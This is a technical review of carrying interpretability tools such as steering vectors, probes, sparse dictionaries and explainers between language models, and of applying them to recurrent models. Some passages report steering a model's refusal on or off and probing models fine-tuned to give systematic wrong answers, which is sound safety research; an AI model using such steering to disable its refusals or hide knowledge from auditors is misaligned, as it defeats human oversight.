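The source model's size did matter when transferring a correctness direction. On ARC, even with prompts from the tool's region, recoveries ranged from −25% to 89% for the two smallest sources and were at least 86% for sources with 2.6 billion parameters or more. The two smallest models' own correctness directions fell short of the five-point gain on ARC that the study required. These directions had little effect to transfer, so the low recoveries don't show that the map failed.

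A tool from a small model can transfer to much larger ones if it works in the small model. *VERS* carried a direction that shortens reasoning from a model with 1.7 billion parameters to models with 8, 30 and 235 billion. It shortened their outputs by 32%, 30% and 35%, about as much as in the source model. Random directions carried through the same maps made outputs 4% to 7% longer. The carried direction also shortened outputs more than a mean-difference direction computed in each larger model, but the two directions differed in how they were found as well as in which model they came from. The larger models answered 98% to 99% of the test questions correctly without steering, so the questions were too easy to show whether steering made their reasoning worse.

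### Probes and steering vectors through the same maps

In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, the general map kept 80% of the sentiment probe's above-chance accuracy but only 54% of the steering vector's effect on refusal. The probe and steering vector concerned different concepts, so this doesn't show whether probes generally transfer better than steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker compared probes and steering vectors for the same concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted all maps on neutral text and used a different rule to transfer each type of tool.

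The study used different directions for probing and steering. Its probes correct the mean difference for the variation within each class, and have AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 in the models they were trained on. The uncorrected mean difference has AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.89 but steers truthfulness much better. When side effects were equal, the best truthfulness probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did. Steering another model with a mapped probe may therefore lose much of the effect even if the map adds no error.

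The twelve comparisons covered two concepts, each tested on six ordered pairs of models. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' above-chance AUC, and transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native vectors' effect. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the steering vector kept a smaller share than the probe.

Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count a share of at least 80% as strong transfer and a share below 50% as weak. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by these thresholds, mostly because the steering share fell between them. One showed strong transfer for the probe alone, and two showed it for both tools. Sadeghi and Becker describe the gap as a tendency in these three models. The comparisons share models and maps, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent ones would.

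Some of the gap arises because AUC cannot exceed 1, which compresses differences between good probes. A carried probe with an AUC of 0.90 keeps 85% of the above-chance AUC of a native probe with an AUC of 0.97, but only 68% of its separation $d'$. Measured by $d'$, the probes in the experiment kept 65% to 79%. They still kept more than the steering vectors did in all six truthfulness comparisons, but in only three of the six sentiment comparisons.

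Carried probes and steering vectors differed more clearly on another concept, questions that a model can't answer. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for it from 4,000 factual questions and the model's own answers. Adding this direction makes a model say more often that it doesn't know. The carried probes kept 82% to 92% of the native $d'$ in the six pairs, but the carried steering vectors produced only 30% to 79% of the native increase in abstentions on questions where the model had given an unstable wrong answer.

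The maps' larger errors on the concept texts might explain these losses, since Armstrong and colleagues' refusal direction recovered only partially until the map's training data included relevant prompts, and then recovered fully. Repeating Sadeghi and Becker's comparison with concept texts in the maps' training data would show whether steering vectors are inherently harder to transfer or only more sensitive to a map's errors.

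### Which layers to connect

Most of these studies connect one layer of each model, usually at the same relative depth. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* tests whether a flexible choice of layers works better. Its method, MATCHA, predicts each layer of the model the tool was built for from a mixture of all the other model's layers, with weights that depend on the input. One projection and a small neural network, shared by all layers, then convert the mixture to that model's coordinates. MATCHA was trained on about 1,000 conversations and tested on 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

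To test probes, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the owner's activations to detect hallucinated answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They then mapped another model's activations into the owner's coordinates and applied the classifier to them. The table gives the classifier's AUC.

| Method | Models of similar size | Smaller model owns the probe | Larger model owns the probe |
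|---|---|---|---|
| Same relative depth, separate linear map for each layer | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Same relative depth, shared nonlinear map | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Learned mixture of layers, shared nonlinear map (MATCHA) | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

The last two rows use the same kind of conversion but choose layers differently. The learned mixture's AUC was 0.004 to 0.037 higher than that of matching by relative depth, which already gave 80% to 97% of the mixture's above-chance performance. The first two rows match layers in the same way, and their AUCs differ by 0.049 to 0.063. How the map was fitted therefore mattered more than the choice of layers. A shared map may do better because it trains on examples from every layer, while each separate linear map must estimate millions of entries from about 1,000 prompts.

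All the AUCs are low, and without the AUC of a native probe on each new model, it isn't clear how much the transfer lost. The learned weights mostly follow relative depth, which supports matching layers that way as a first approximation, but they spread over a band of neighbouring layers. Keeping only the layer with the highest weight made the mapped activations much less accurate. But MATCHA was trained to use the whole mixture, so this doesn't show how well a map trained on one layer would work.

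Choosing the layer to intervene at can be harder than choosing the mapping method. Armstrong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B's own refusal direction induced no refusals at any strength when applied at a quarter or half of the model's depth, but at three quarters it made the model refuse every harmless request. They moved the whole experiment for that model to the deeper layer, which they had found using the native direction. Someone transferring a tool to a new model wouldn't have that direction.

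### A steering vector for every word

The *Jacobian lens* provides thousands of steering vectors at once, and so a much broader test of whether models correspond. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in 2026 to study Claude models. It starts from the output embedding $u_t$ of a token $t$. To find which change at an earlier layer $\ell$ would raise that token's score, the lens averages the effect of small changes at that layer over many passages and positions:

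$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{p' \ge p} \frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\right], \qquad v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,p}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $L$ is the last layer. The sum covers the current position and all later ones. On average, a small push along $v_t$ raises the token's score more than a push of the same length in any other direction. If the layers between $\ell$ and $L$ swap two coordinates, a token with the output embedding $(1, 0)$ has the lens vector $(0, 1)$. Adding its output embedding at layer $\ell$ would raise the score of a different token.

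In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) used the lens to test whether a rotation can carry steering vectors between models. The Platonic representation hypothesis is that models trained on different data, including text and images, converge on a shared representation of the world. For each of 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, they fitted a rotation on the lens vectors of 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors of 300 other words to the target model. They then steered the target with each carried vector and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 words other than the intended one changed. A vector for "dog", for example, should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". The table gives the average rank correlation between these changes and those that the target's own vector produced.

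| Map | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation between lens vectors | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Ridge regression between lens vectors | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Unrestricted linear map between output embeddings | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or less | 0 or less |

The rotation achieved 92% of ridge regression's correlation. The third row also directly compares the embedding maps of Han and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues with lens vectors. The embedding maps do moderately worse in middle and late layers and much worse near the input. At 20% to 33% of the models' depth, the output embeddings scored only 0.44 to 0.48, compared with 0.85 to 0.86 for lens vectors. Maps fitted on ordinary activations also did well, at 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for ridge regression, so the lens isn't necessary for transferring word vectors between language models.

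This success for rotations seems to contradict *Thinking in Different Spaces*, where rotations predicted the target's activations worse than a map fitted on shuffled pairs, but the two results use different measures. If the rotated and true activations have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, then $R^2 = 2\rho - 1$. A correlation of 0.4 gives −0.2, although the rotated activation still carries information. Ridge regression, unlike a rotation, can shrink its prediction, which raises $R^2$ to $\rho^2$, or 0.16. Murphy and Brostow rescaled each steering vector and then compared rankings, so their measure doesn't penalise a wrong length. It also doesn't show whether the transferred vector has as strong an effect as the native one.

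Normalisation partly explains why a rotation works. A transformer's weights can absorb a rotation of the residual stream, but normalisation prevents them from absorbing unequal stretching in the same way, so the angles between one model's lens vectors are not arbitrary. This doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that both models learn the same relations among concepts, and leave testing this to future work.

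### From text to images

The same method carries vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Qwen3-VL divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each. The patches don't correspond to words in a vocabulary, but the lens can give every word a vector at the patches by tracing the model's answers back to them. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 1,446 words and carried vector differences such as "elephant" minus "dog" from four language models, three of them trained only on text.

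One test used images with a dog in each half and added the carried difference to the patches of one half. Qwen3-VL then reported the new object in that half alone in 92% of trials. It did so in every trial with Qwen3-VL's own vector, and in none with a rotation fitted on shuffled words. On whole photographs of the original object, the carried difference changed the answer in 87% of trials. It still produced the new word in 26% to 38% of trials on unrelated photographs and blank images, so the effect depends partly on what is in the image and partly on a push toward the new word regardless of the image.

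Qwen3-VL was trained on text paired with images, which could have created the correspondence. Murphy and Brostow therefore also used 19 image classifiers trained only to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, without any text. They fitted rotations on 582 to 588 category names and tested them on 120 others. Vectors carried from language models to classifiers raised the right category's score, relative to the other categories, by 3.1 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies its odds by about 20. Vectors carried from classifiers to language models raised the right word by a similar amount. The effect was positive in both directions for all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model.

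The carried vectors had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the native vectors, which raised the scores by 13.5 in the classifiers and 15.7 in the language models. About two thirds of the increase in the classifiers was shared with closely related categories, so a carried vector for one breed of dog may mostly represent dogs in general. The intended category's score rose more than those of all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

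The correspondence also depended on how the vision model was trained. DINO models, which learn from images without category labels, had activations that resembled those of language models, but their lens vectors didn't correspond. Murphy and Brostow conclude that lens vectors correspond only when training ends in a semantic output, such as words or named categories. People named the categories, so the classifiers had learned distinctions that language already makes. Their agreement with language models is therefore weaker evidence that any model would learn the same representation from the world alone.

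## Carrying dictionaries and trained explainers to other models

A transferred steering vector that is slightly too short or a few degrees off still pushes the target model in roughly the right direction, and the experimenter can adjust its strength. A dictionary has thousands of directions, too many to adjust by hand, and its encoder also determines which latents are active. Depending on the dictionary, a latent is active only if its score exceeds a learned threshold or is among the $k$ highest.

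Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1 and scores 0.5, 1.1 and 2 on three passages. If a map shrinks every score by a fifth, they become 0.4, 0.88 and 1.6. A probe with these scores would keep its AUC, because the order is the same. But the latent is now inactive on the second passage, so it adds nothing to that passage's reconstruction. A dictionary that keeps the $k$ highest scores still selects the same latents when all scores shrink by the same factor. But if the map's errors differ between latents, an irrelevant latent can displace a relevant one.

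Errors also build up, because the dictionary's own reconstruction error comes on top of the errors of the two maps.

### From small models to larger ones

Chen and colleagues carried dictionaries from a smaller to a larger model in three model families. They fitted the affine maps on 180,000 passages of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The table shows how well the carried dictionaries worked without further training. The last column shows the damage from the maps alone, when the larger model's activations go into the smaller model's space and back without a dictionary.

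| Source → target | Unexplained variance, on source → on target | Increase in loss, on source → on target | Increase in loss from maps alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m → Pythia-160m | 17% → 52% | 0.36 → 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 Small → GPT-2 Medium | 11% → 39% | 0.08 → 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B → Gemma-2-9B | 21% → 42% | 0.50 → 0.85 | 0.30 |

A loss increase of 2.16 means that the larger Pythia model typically gives the correct next token about 12% of the probability it gave before. For Gemma, the total increase of 0.85 is close to the sum of the dictionary's own error (0.50) and the maps' error (0.30). For GPT-2, that sum is 0.12, but the carried dictionary raised the loss by eight times that amount.

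The limit on dimensions that Chen and colleagues offer as a partial explanation can't account for this, because the maps alone have the same limit and did little harm. The way they trained the maps may be responsible, because penalising round-trip errors encourages the maps to store information about the larger model in directions that the smaller model barely uses. The second map can recover that information, but the smaller model's dictionary has no latents for those directions and would discard it. Measuring the dictionary's reconstruction before applying the second map would test this.

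### The carried dictionary as a starting point

A transferred dictionary that reconstructs poorly can still save computation if training continues from it. For the Pythia pair, Chen and colleagues reached explained variances of around 90% with 30% to 50% less computation than when they started from random weights. These savings account for the computation used to fit the maps, about 1% of a full training run.

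The estimated saving doesn't count the computation used to train the source dictionary, which was about two thirds of what a new dictionary for the target took. Only someone who already has the source dictionary gets the full saving. Someone who needs dictionaries for both models would save about 18% to 30% of the total, if the same percentages held for a complete run. The estimates also leave out the computation needed to run the models and record their activations. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved.

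The advantage of starting from a carried dictionary seems to shrink as the compute budget grows. Chen and colleagues modeled reconstruction error as a power of compute, $C$. For Pythia, the error fell as $C^{-0.16}$ from random weights and $C^{-0.14}$ from the carried dictionary. For GPT-2, the exponents were −0.15 and −0.10. The researchers describe these fits as approximate, so the curves don't show at what budget the advantage would disappear.

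The latents' directions changed less during training when they started from the carried dictionary. Their old labels might therefore still apply, and reusing them could save more work than the reduction in computation does, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the labels still fit. The new dictionary also tended to inherit latents that were never active in the old one.

### Probes built on carried latents

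A *sparse probe* classifies text using only a few latents. For each of eight tasks, Chen and colleagues chose the 1 to 50 latents whose average activity in Pythia-70m differed most between the classes, and trained a probe on them. They then carried the dictionary to Pythia-160m and applied the same probe to the same latents. The transferred probe did better than a probe on random latents in most tasks, but did badly on the code and language tasks.

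Retraining the probe on the target with the same latents made it nearly as accurate as a probe using latents from a native dictionary. The carried latents therefore still distinguished the classes, but the old probe's weights were wrong for their new activation levels. The GPT-2 pair showed the same pattern. Retraining fixes the problem but requires labelled examples from the target, which the transfer was meant to avoid.

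Without this repair, an ordinary probe trained on whole activations from Pythia-70m was about as accurate as a native probe when applied to activations mapped from Pythia-160m. Using a dictionary for these classification tasks added a step that could fail.

### Steering the language of an answer

Chen and colleagues also used their maps to transfer steering vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another language. Each vector was the mean difference between activations on text in the target language and on its English translation. They added each vector while the model answered 163 prompts that didn't ask for a particular language. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language for eight of the 20 languages.

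| Language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all 20 languages, vectors carried to the smaller model worked in 29% of answers, compared with 54% for the smaller model's own vectors. Transfer was better for languages that are common in OpenWebText, as expected from Armstrong and colleagues' coverage argument, because a map fitted on mostly English pages is based on little data about how either model represents Latvian.

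The larger model's own vectors are a doubtful baseline. They almost never worked for nine languages whose codes are consecutive in alphabetical order, from French (fr) to Romanian (ro), although the smaller model's own vectors worked at least some of the time for all nine. A fault in the run seems more likely than a property of those languages. The low baseline also inflates recovery, the ratio of carried to native performance, which Chen and colleagues capped at 100%. French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese therefore count as perfect transfers. Chen and colleagues describe languages as transferring either well or poorly, but several fall in between when vectors are carried from the larger model to the smaller one, with recoveries of 70% for Swedish, 60% for Danish and 56% for Greek.

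Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well between the chat versions. Chen and colleagues computed these vectors at the last token of a chat prompt, next to formatting tokens that web pages don't contain, so they suspect that the maps are the problem here too.

### Which latents carry well

To see which latents keep their function after the transfer, Chen and colleagues multiplied each latent's activity at a token by its direct contribution to the score of the token that came next. They correlated this product between the source and target models. A high correlation means the latent is active in the same places and raises the scores of the same next tokens.

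Chen and colleagues sorted the latents into structural and semantic ones by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. Latents that were active on every version of a sentence counted as structural, such as one for the last comma in a list. Those active on only some versions, such as one for animals, counted as semantic. In GPT-2, structural latents mostly transferred fairly well, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings, which a smaller model's dictionary would lack. Frequency could also contribute, because structural latents are active on more of the text used to fit the maps.

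A few latents kept their known roles. Two latents in GPT-2 Small write mostly to directions that have almost no effect on the output layer, and they still did so after the transfer. Another makes a later attention head attend to the marker that opens the text, which effectively switches the head off. It did the same to a head in GPT-2 Medium, but it also had the opposite effect elsewhere in that model, and Chen and colleagues could not explain why.

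### A rotation between models trained from different seeds

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models* (2024) proposed that the spaces spanned by different models' dictionaries might be similar up to a rotation, even if the individual latents differ. McCann later tested a strong version of this idea on models that differed only in their random seed.

McCann's study was very small and took about nine hours on one consumer graphics card, according to the original post, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026). The bracket-matching transformers had two layers and 104,448 parameters. The Pythia-70m copies had six layers, and McCann trained and tested their dictionaries on 65,536 tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues used 4 billion for a full training run.

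| Dictionary applied to | Explained variance, unaligned | After one rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket-matching models, internal layers | below 0 | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Pythia-70m copies, by layer | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| One Pythia-70m copy, early and final checkpoints | −0.86 | 0.73 |

The last row compares a single training run at 3,000 and 143,000 steps, and suggests that a dictionary can become outdated as training continues, even with the same seed. McCann considers this the least certain result because it comes from one layer and one pair of checkpoints.

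The recovered scores are weaker evidence of shared latents than they appear. As a baseline, McCann applied the bracket-matching dictionaries to random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the dictionaries explained 94% to 98% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore score highly on meaningless vectors as long as their overall distribution is right. A rotation that aligned the distributions but not the concepts could have restored most of the score. This may be why the latents' activity on different Pythia copies remained only moderately correlated after rotation.

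McCann also trained a separate dictionary on each Pythia copy and compared their decoder directions. In the intermediate layers, the best match for each latent had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that decoder similarity, a common measure of whether models share features, can be high even when the encoder fails completely. But if the models' coordinates are related by a random rotation, their decoder directions shouldn't match either. The best match among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16.

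The dictionaries may instead have started from the same random weights and moved little during training, which is the problem Paulo and Belrose suspected in Gemma Scope. This is plausible because there was so little training text. Repeating the comparison with a different seed for each dictionary would settle it. Shared starting weights wouldn't affect the result that a rotation restores reconstruction, because each comparison in that experiment used a single dictionary.

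McCann recommends rotating steering vectors in the same way, but tested only unrotated ones. The post lists an improvement after rotation as a prediction.

### One dictionary for several models

A single dictionary trained on several models at once doesn't need to be converted afterwards. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one on four base models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from different developers: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The models share a numbered list of 32,768 latents. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so latent 500 corresponds to a different direction in each, but training pushes all four directions to represent the same concept.

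The four models tokenize text differently, so Ognev and colleagues cut each passage at points where all four tokenizers had covered the same text and recorded the activations there. Each encoder then scores every latent. The method rescales the four score vectors to equal norm, adds them, and activates the same 128 latents in every model, choosing those with the highest totals. Without the rescaling, Gemma's much larger activations would account for 93% of the total. Each model's latents then have to reconstruct the activations of all four models.

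In half of the training steps, only one randomly chosen model is used to select the latents. This prepares the dictionary for ordinary use, when a researcher runs only the model of interest. The table shows how well the dictionaries work in that setting, averaged over the four models. Loss recovered here compares the reconstruction with a baseline that replaces every activation with the average activation, which is less destructive than replacing it with zeros.

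| Dictionary | Explained variance | Loss recovered | KL divergence from intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionary for each model | 83.1% | 96.3% | 0.274 |
| SharedSAE | 80.3% | 95.7% | 0.330 |
| USAE | 76.0% | 92.5% | 0.515 |
| SPARC | 61.3% | 77.0% | 1.534 |
| Crosscoder | 57.4% | 88.2% | 0.869 |

SharedSAE retained 96.6% of the separate dictionaries' explained variance. The last three rows show earlier kinds of jointly trained dictionaries. In USAE training, one randomly chosen model encodes each batch and all the models decode it. SPARC always selects latents jointly during training, and its average is low mostly because it explained only 25% of Gemma's variance when latents were selected using Gemma alone.

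A typical latent's activity in two models was correlated 1.8 times as strongly as when separate dictionaries were matched after training. But when 128 latents were selected separately for each of the four models on the same text, only 59 on average were common to all four. Training directly rewards some of this agreement. In a smaller experiment, removing the requirement to reconstruct the other models' activations lowered the typical correlation from 0.87 to 0.70.

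Training did not use the latents' labels, so they are a better test of shared meaning. Ognev and colleagues had an automated pipeline write one description per latent and scored its clarity, which is roughly how well the description predicts what activates the latent. For 17% of the latents, the description scored at least 0.9 in at least one model. Across all the models, these descriptions averaged 0.85, so a clear description from one model usually works in the others. But most latents had no clear description to transfer. (The separate dictionaries were no easier to label.)

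The descriptions were less reliable about what the latents do. They averaged only 0.21 on faithfulness, which concerns how changing a latent affects the model's output. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models share the latents' meanings more fully than their functions.

### Adding a new model to a frozen dictionary

To add a model, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything learned from the original four and train only the new model's encoder, decoder and biases. The new model learns to use the latents that the original models select for the same text, and for half of the training it selects latents by itself. The latents keep their existing descriptions.

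Each of the four models was held out in turn and then added to a dictionary trained on the other three. On average, this dictionary explained 97.9% as much of the added model's variance as the model's own dictionary did. The figure was 97.2% for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different form of attention in three quarters of its blocks. It was 100.6% for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B and 101.0% for Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B. Without the practice in selecting latents alone, the dictionary explained only 35% of the variance in Qwen3.5, compared with 78% with it.

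In these experiments, a fitted linear map preserved much of the latents' pattern of activity but gave much worse reconstruction than a trained encoder and decoder. When Ognev and colleagues connected the held-out Gemma model to one of the original models through a linear map, explained variance was 69% of that of Gemma's own dictionary, compared with 98% for the trained pair. The latents' activity had a typical correlation of 0.72 with the original models, compared with 0.79 for the trained pair.

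The closest check on whether the old descriptions fit the added models covers six latents for specific concepts. Their activity in the added models correlated with their activity in the original models at 0.64 to 0.99. Ognev and colleagues picked these latents because they behaved consistently in all four original models, so they may transfer better than most. All the models have about 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the training text was English.

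Adding one of the held-out models took 45 to 49 minutes on a single GPU. This approach mainly saves labelling work, because the new model still needs an encoder and decoder as large as those of a separate dictionary.

### An explainer trained on a smaller model

A *natural-language autoencoder* describes activations in sentences rather than with a list of latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in 2026. It uses two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short explanation, and the reconstructor reads only that explanation and predicts the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the explanation has to contain information about the activation.

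Training such a pair for every model takes a lot of compute. In *VERS*, Vitenko trained one on Qwen3-1.7B, using about 900,000 text positions, and tried to reuse it on larger Qwen3 models. To get a steering direction, Vitenko edited the explanations at 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt, replacing each prediction of what came next with a prediction that the solution would continue. The direction is the average difference between the reconstructions from the edited and original explanations.

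This direction shortened reasoning by about a third in models with up to 235 billion parameters, after Vitenko tuned its strength for each model. On competition problems, it shortened the three larger models' outputs by only 11% to 23% and lowered their accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. Steering uses only the direction and a map, so its success doesn't show that the explainer can read a larger model.

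To test that, Vitenko mapped a larger model's activations to the small model's space, used the verbaliser to explain them, reconstructed them from the explanations, and mapped the results back. The table gives the share of variance preserved on web and chat text, after rescaling all activations to length one.

| Model | Explainer and maps | Maps alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (source) | 0.632 (no maps needed) | – |
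| Qwen3-8B | 0.334 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.386 | 0.686 |

In the 8B model, the maps alone lose 42% of the variance, and adding the explainer loses another 25 percentage points. In the 30B model, the losses are about equal, at 31% and 30 points. A better map could therefore help at least as much as a better explainer, although *VERS* attributes most of the loss to the step through text. The explainer is also much weaker on reasoning text, where it kept only 0.304 of the variance even on its own model.

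The explanations can be partly wrong on the source model too. In one example, the verbaliser correctly described a contradiction in a solution but quoted a sentence that the solution didn't contain.

An auditor would want the explainer to show how the larger model differs from the smaller one. Vitenko tested this at about 964 paragraph breaks where both models had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. If the explanations reflected the larger model's own state, they should have mentioned doubt more often where that model was more likely than the smaller one to express it. The correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B model, so the explanations mostly described the shared text.

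## Applying transformer methods to recurrent models

The transfers described so far move a particular vector, dictionary or explainer into another model. With recurrent models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory, researchers have mostly reused the method and rebuilt each tool from the new model's own activations. These experiments show which methods depend on the transformer's design, but provide less evidence about whether the two kinds of model share representations.

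### How a recurrent model remembers

A transformer's attention modules can read stored information about every earlier token, so the store grows with the length of the text. A recurrent model keeps a *state*, a fixed-size array of numbers that it updates at every token. Long texts therefore take less computation to process, but the model has to compress everything it may need later into the state.

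Mamba, one of the two recurrent families discussed here, has a separate state in every layer. If $x_t$ is the input to the state at token $t$, the state $s_t$ and the output $y_t$ are

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D x_t.$$

The entries of $A_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the old state the layer keeps. $B_t$ determines what the new token adds, and $C_t$ determines what the layer reads out. Mamba computes all three from the current token, so it can keep a name in the state for a long time and ignore the filler words that follow.

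Each Mamba layer expands the token's residual vector to twice its width and applies a short convolution, which takes a weighted sum over the current token and the few before it. The layer then updates its state, multiplies the resulting output by a gate computed from the residual vector, shrinks the result to the original width and adds it to the residual stream. Mamba therefore has the same kind of residual stream as a transformer, although it has no separate attention and feed-forward modules. RWKV, the other family, alternates modules that maintain a state with modules that resemble feed-forward networks.

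Suppose a layer's state is a single number, a city's name adds 1 to it, and the layer keeps 90% of the state at each later token. Three tokens after the name, the state is still 0.73. If $C_t$ is 0 at that token, the layer writes nothing about the city to the residual stream, and a probe on the residual stream may not detect the city. If $C_t$ is 1 at the next token, the layer can still retrieve 0.66. Researchers can therefore probe and intervene on the state as well as the residual stream.

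### Methods that need only a residual stream

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied three transformer interpretability methods to Mamba and RWKV. The first was steering by mean difference, using the seven behaviours and paired multiple-choice prompts from Panickssery and colleagues. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-v5 7B on chat data and compared them with transformers of similar size. BTLM-3B was the closest match for Mamba because both had the same pretraining data and fine-tuning.

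Steering worked best at the middle layers in every model. In Mamba, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 (for survival instinct), compared with at most 0.20 in BTLM (for hallucination). Steering Mamba had little or no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Steering also affected those two behaviours less in RWKV than in Llama 2 7B, but the effects in RWKV were steadier as steering strength increased and more consistent across layers.

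These effects are small, and Paulo and colleagues' summary could exaggerate them. For each positive strength they report the layer with the highest probability of the behaviour, and for each negative strength the layer with the lowest. With dozens of layers to choose from, even random vectors would seem to shift the behaviour in the intended direction, and the study does not include random vectors for comparison.

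The second method was the *tuned lens*, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. A simpler version, the logit lens, applies the model's final normalisation and output embeddings directly to the intermediate activation $h_\ell$. The tuned lens first passes the activation through an affine map,

$$h_\ell \mapsto M_\ell h_\ell + m_\ell,$$

which the experimenter trains separately for each layer so that the resulting prediction resembles the model's final one.

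Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4 3B. As in transformers, the lenses predicted the next token better at each successive layer and beat the logit lens throughout. At the same relative depth, however, Mamba's lenses had higher perplexity than those for RWKV and the transformer Pythia. Paulo and colleagues suspect that this happens because Mamba uses one embedding table for both input and output, not because it is recurrent. With a shared table, an early activation that still resembles the token just read decodes to that same token. Testing a transformer with a shared table would show whether they are right.

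The third method uses probes to recover correct answers from models trained to give wrong ones. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven classification tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. The first two columns of the table give the average AUC for detecting the correct answer. The last two are for an anomaly detector for telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's. It measures how far the probe's outputs at all layers lie from their usual values on Alice's easy questions.

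| Probe | Correct answer, Mamba | Correct answer, BTLM | Anomaly, Mamba | Anomaly, BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Probes worked slightly better on Mamba, and anomaly detection worked slightly better on the transformer. Both differences are small compared with the variation between tasks. The mean-difference probe reached 0.98 on sentiment in Mamba but was near chance in both models on modular addition and squaring. The fine-tuned models' own answers to Bob's hard questions had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.91, which suggests the training produced the intended errors on some tasks but not others, so the averages probably include tasks with little concealed knowledge to recover.

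Comparing architectures by probe accuracy also requires suitable labels. In a well-known experiment, researchers train a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then probe its activations for the contents of each square. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, cite Torres's *Othello Mamba* (2024) as an example of linear probing in Mamba. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the original Othello transformer represents squares as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white, so comparing architectures using black and white labels could mislead.

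In a recheck, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured a linear probe's accuracy as 98.6% with the player-relative labels and 74.5% with the colour labels. Guessing only from where discs were placed, ignoring later flips, is more accurate than the colour-label probe. A Mamba model that scored 75% with colour labels could therefore still have an accurate linear representation of the board.

### Methods that depend on particular components

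Transformer methods are harder to apply to facts and algorithms, because researchers have traced these in transformers to attention and feed-forward modules that Mamba lacks. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size.

They began with *activation patching*. The model reads "Michael Jordan professionally played", then the same prompt about Pelé. On a second run of the Pelé prompt, the experimenter replaces one activation with its value from the Jordan prompt and checks whether "basketball" becomes more likely. The indirect effect of that activation is

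$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability of "basketball". It is 1 if the patch fully restores the original answer and 0 if it does nothing.

Sharma and colleagues patched Mamba's residual stream across 400 facts and found a pattern similar to the one in transformers. Activations at the last subject token mattered in the early and middle layers, and activations at the last prompt token mattered in the late layers. The switch was sharper in Mamba, at about layer 46 of 64. Feed-forward modules in transformers have a strong effect only at the subject, but when they patched Mamba's individual components, they found none that did.

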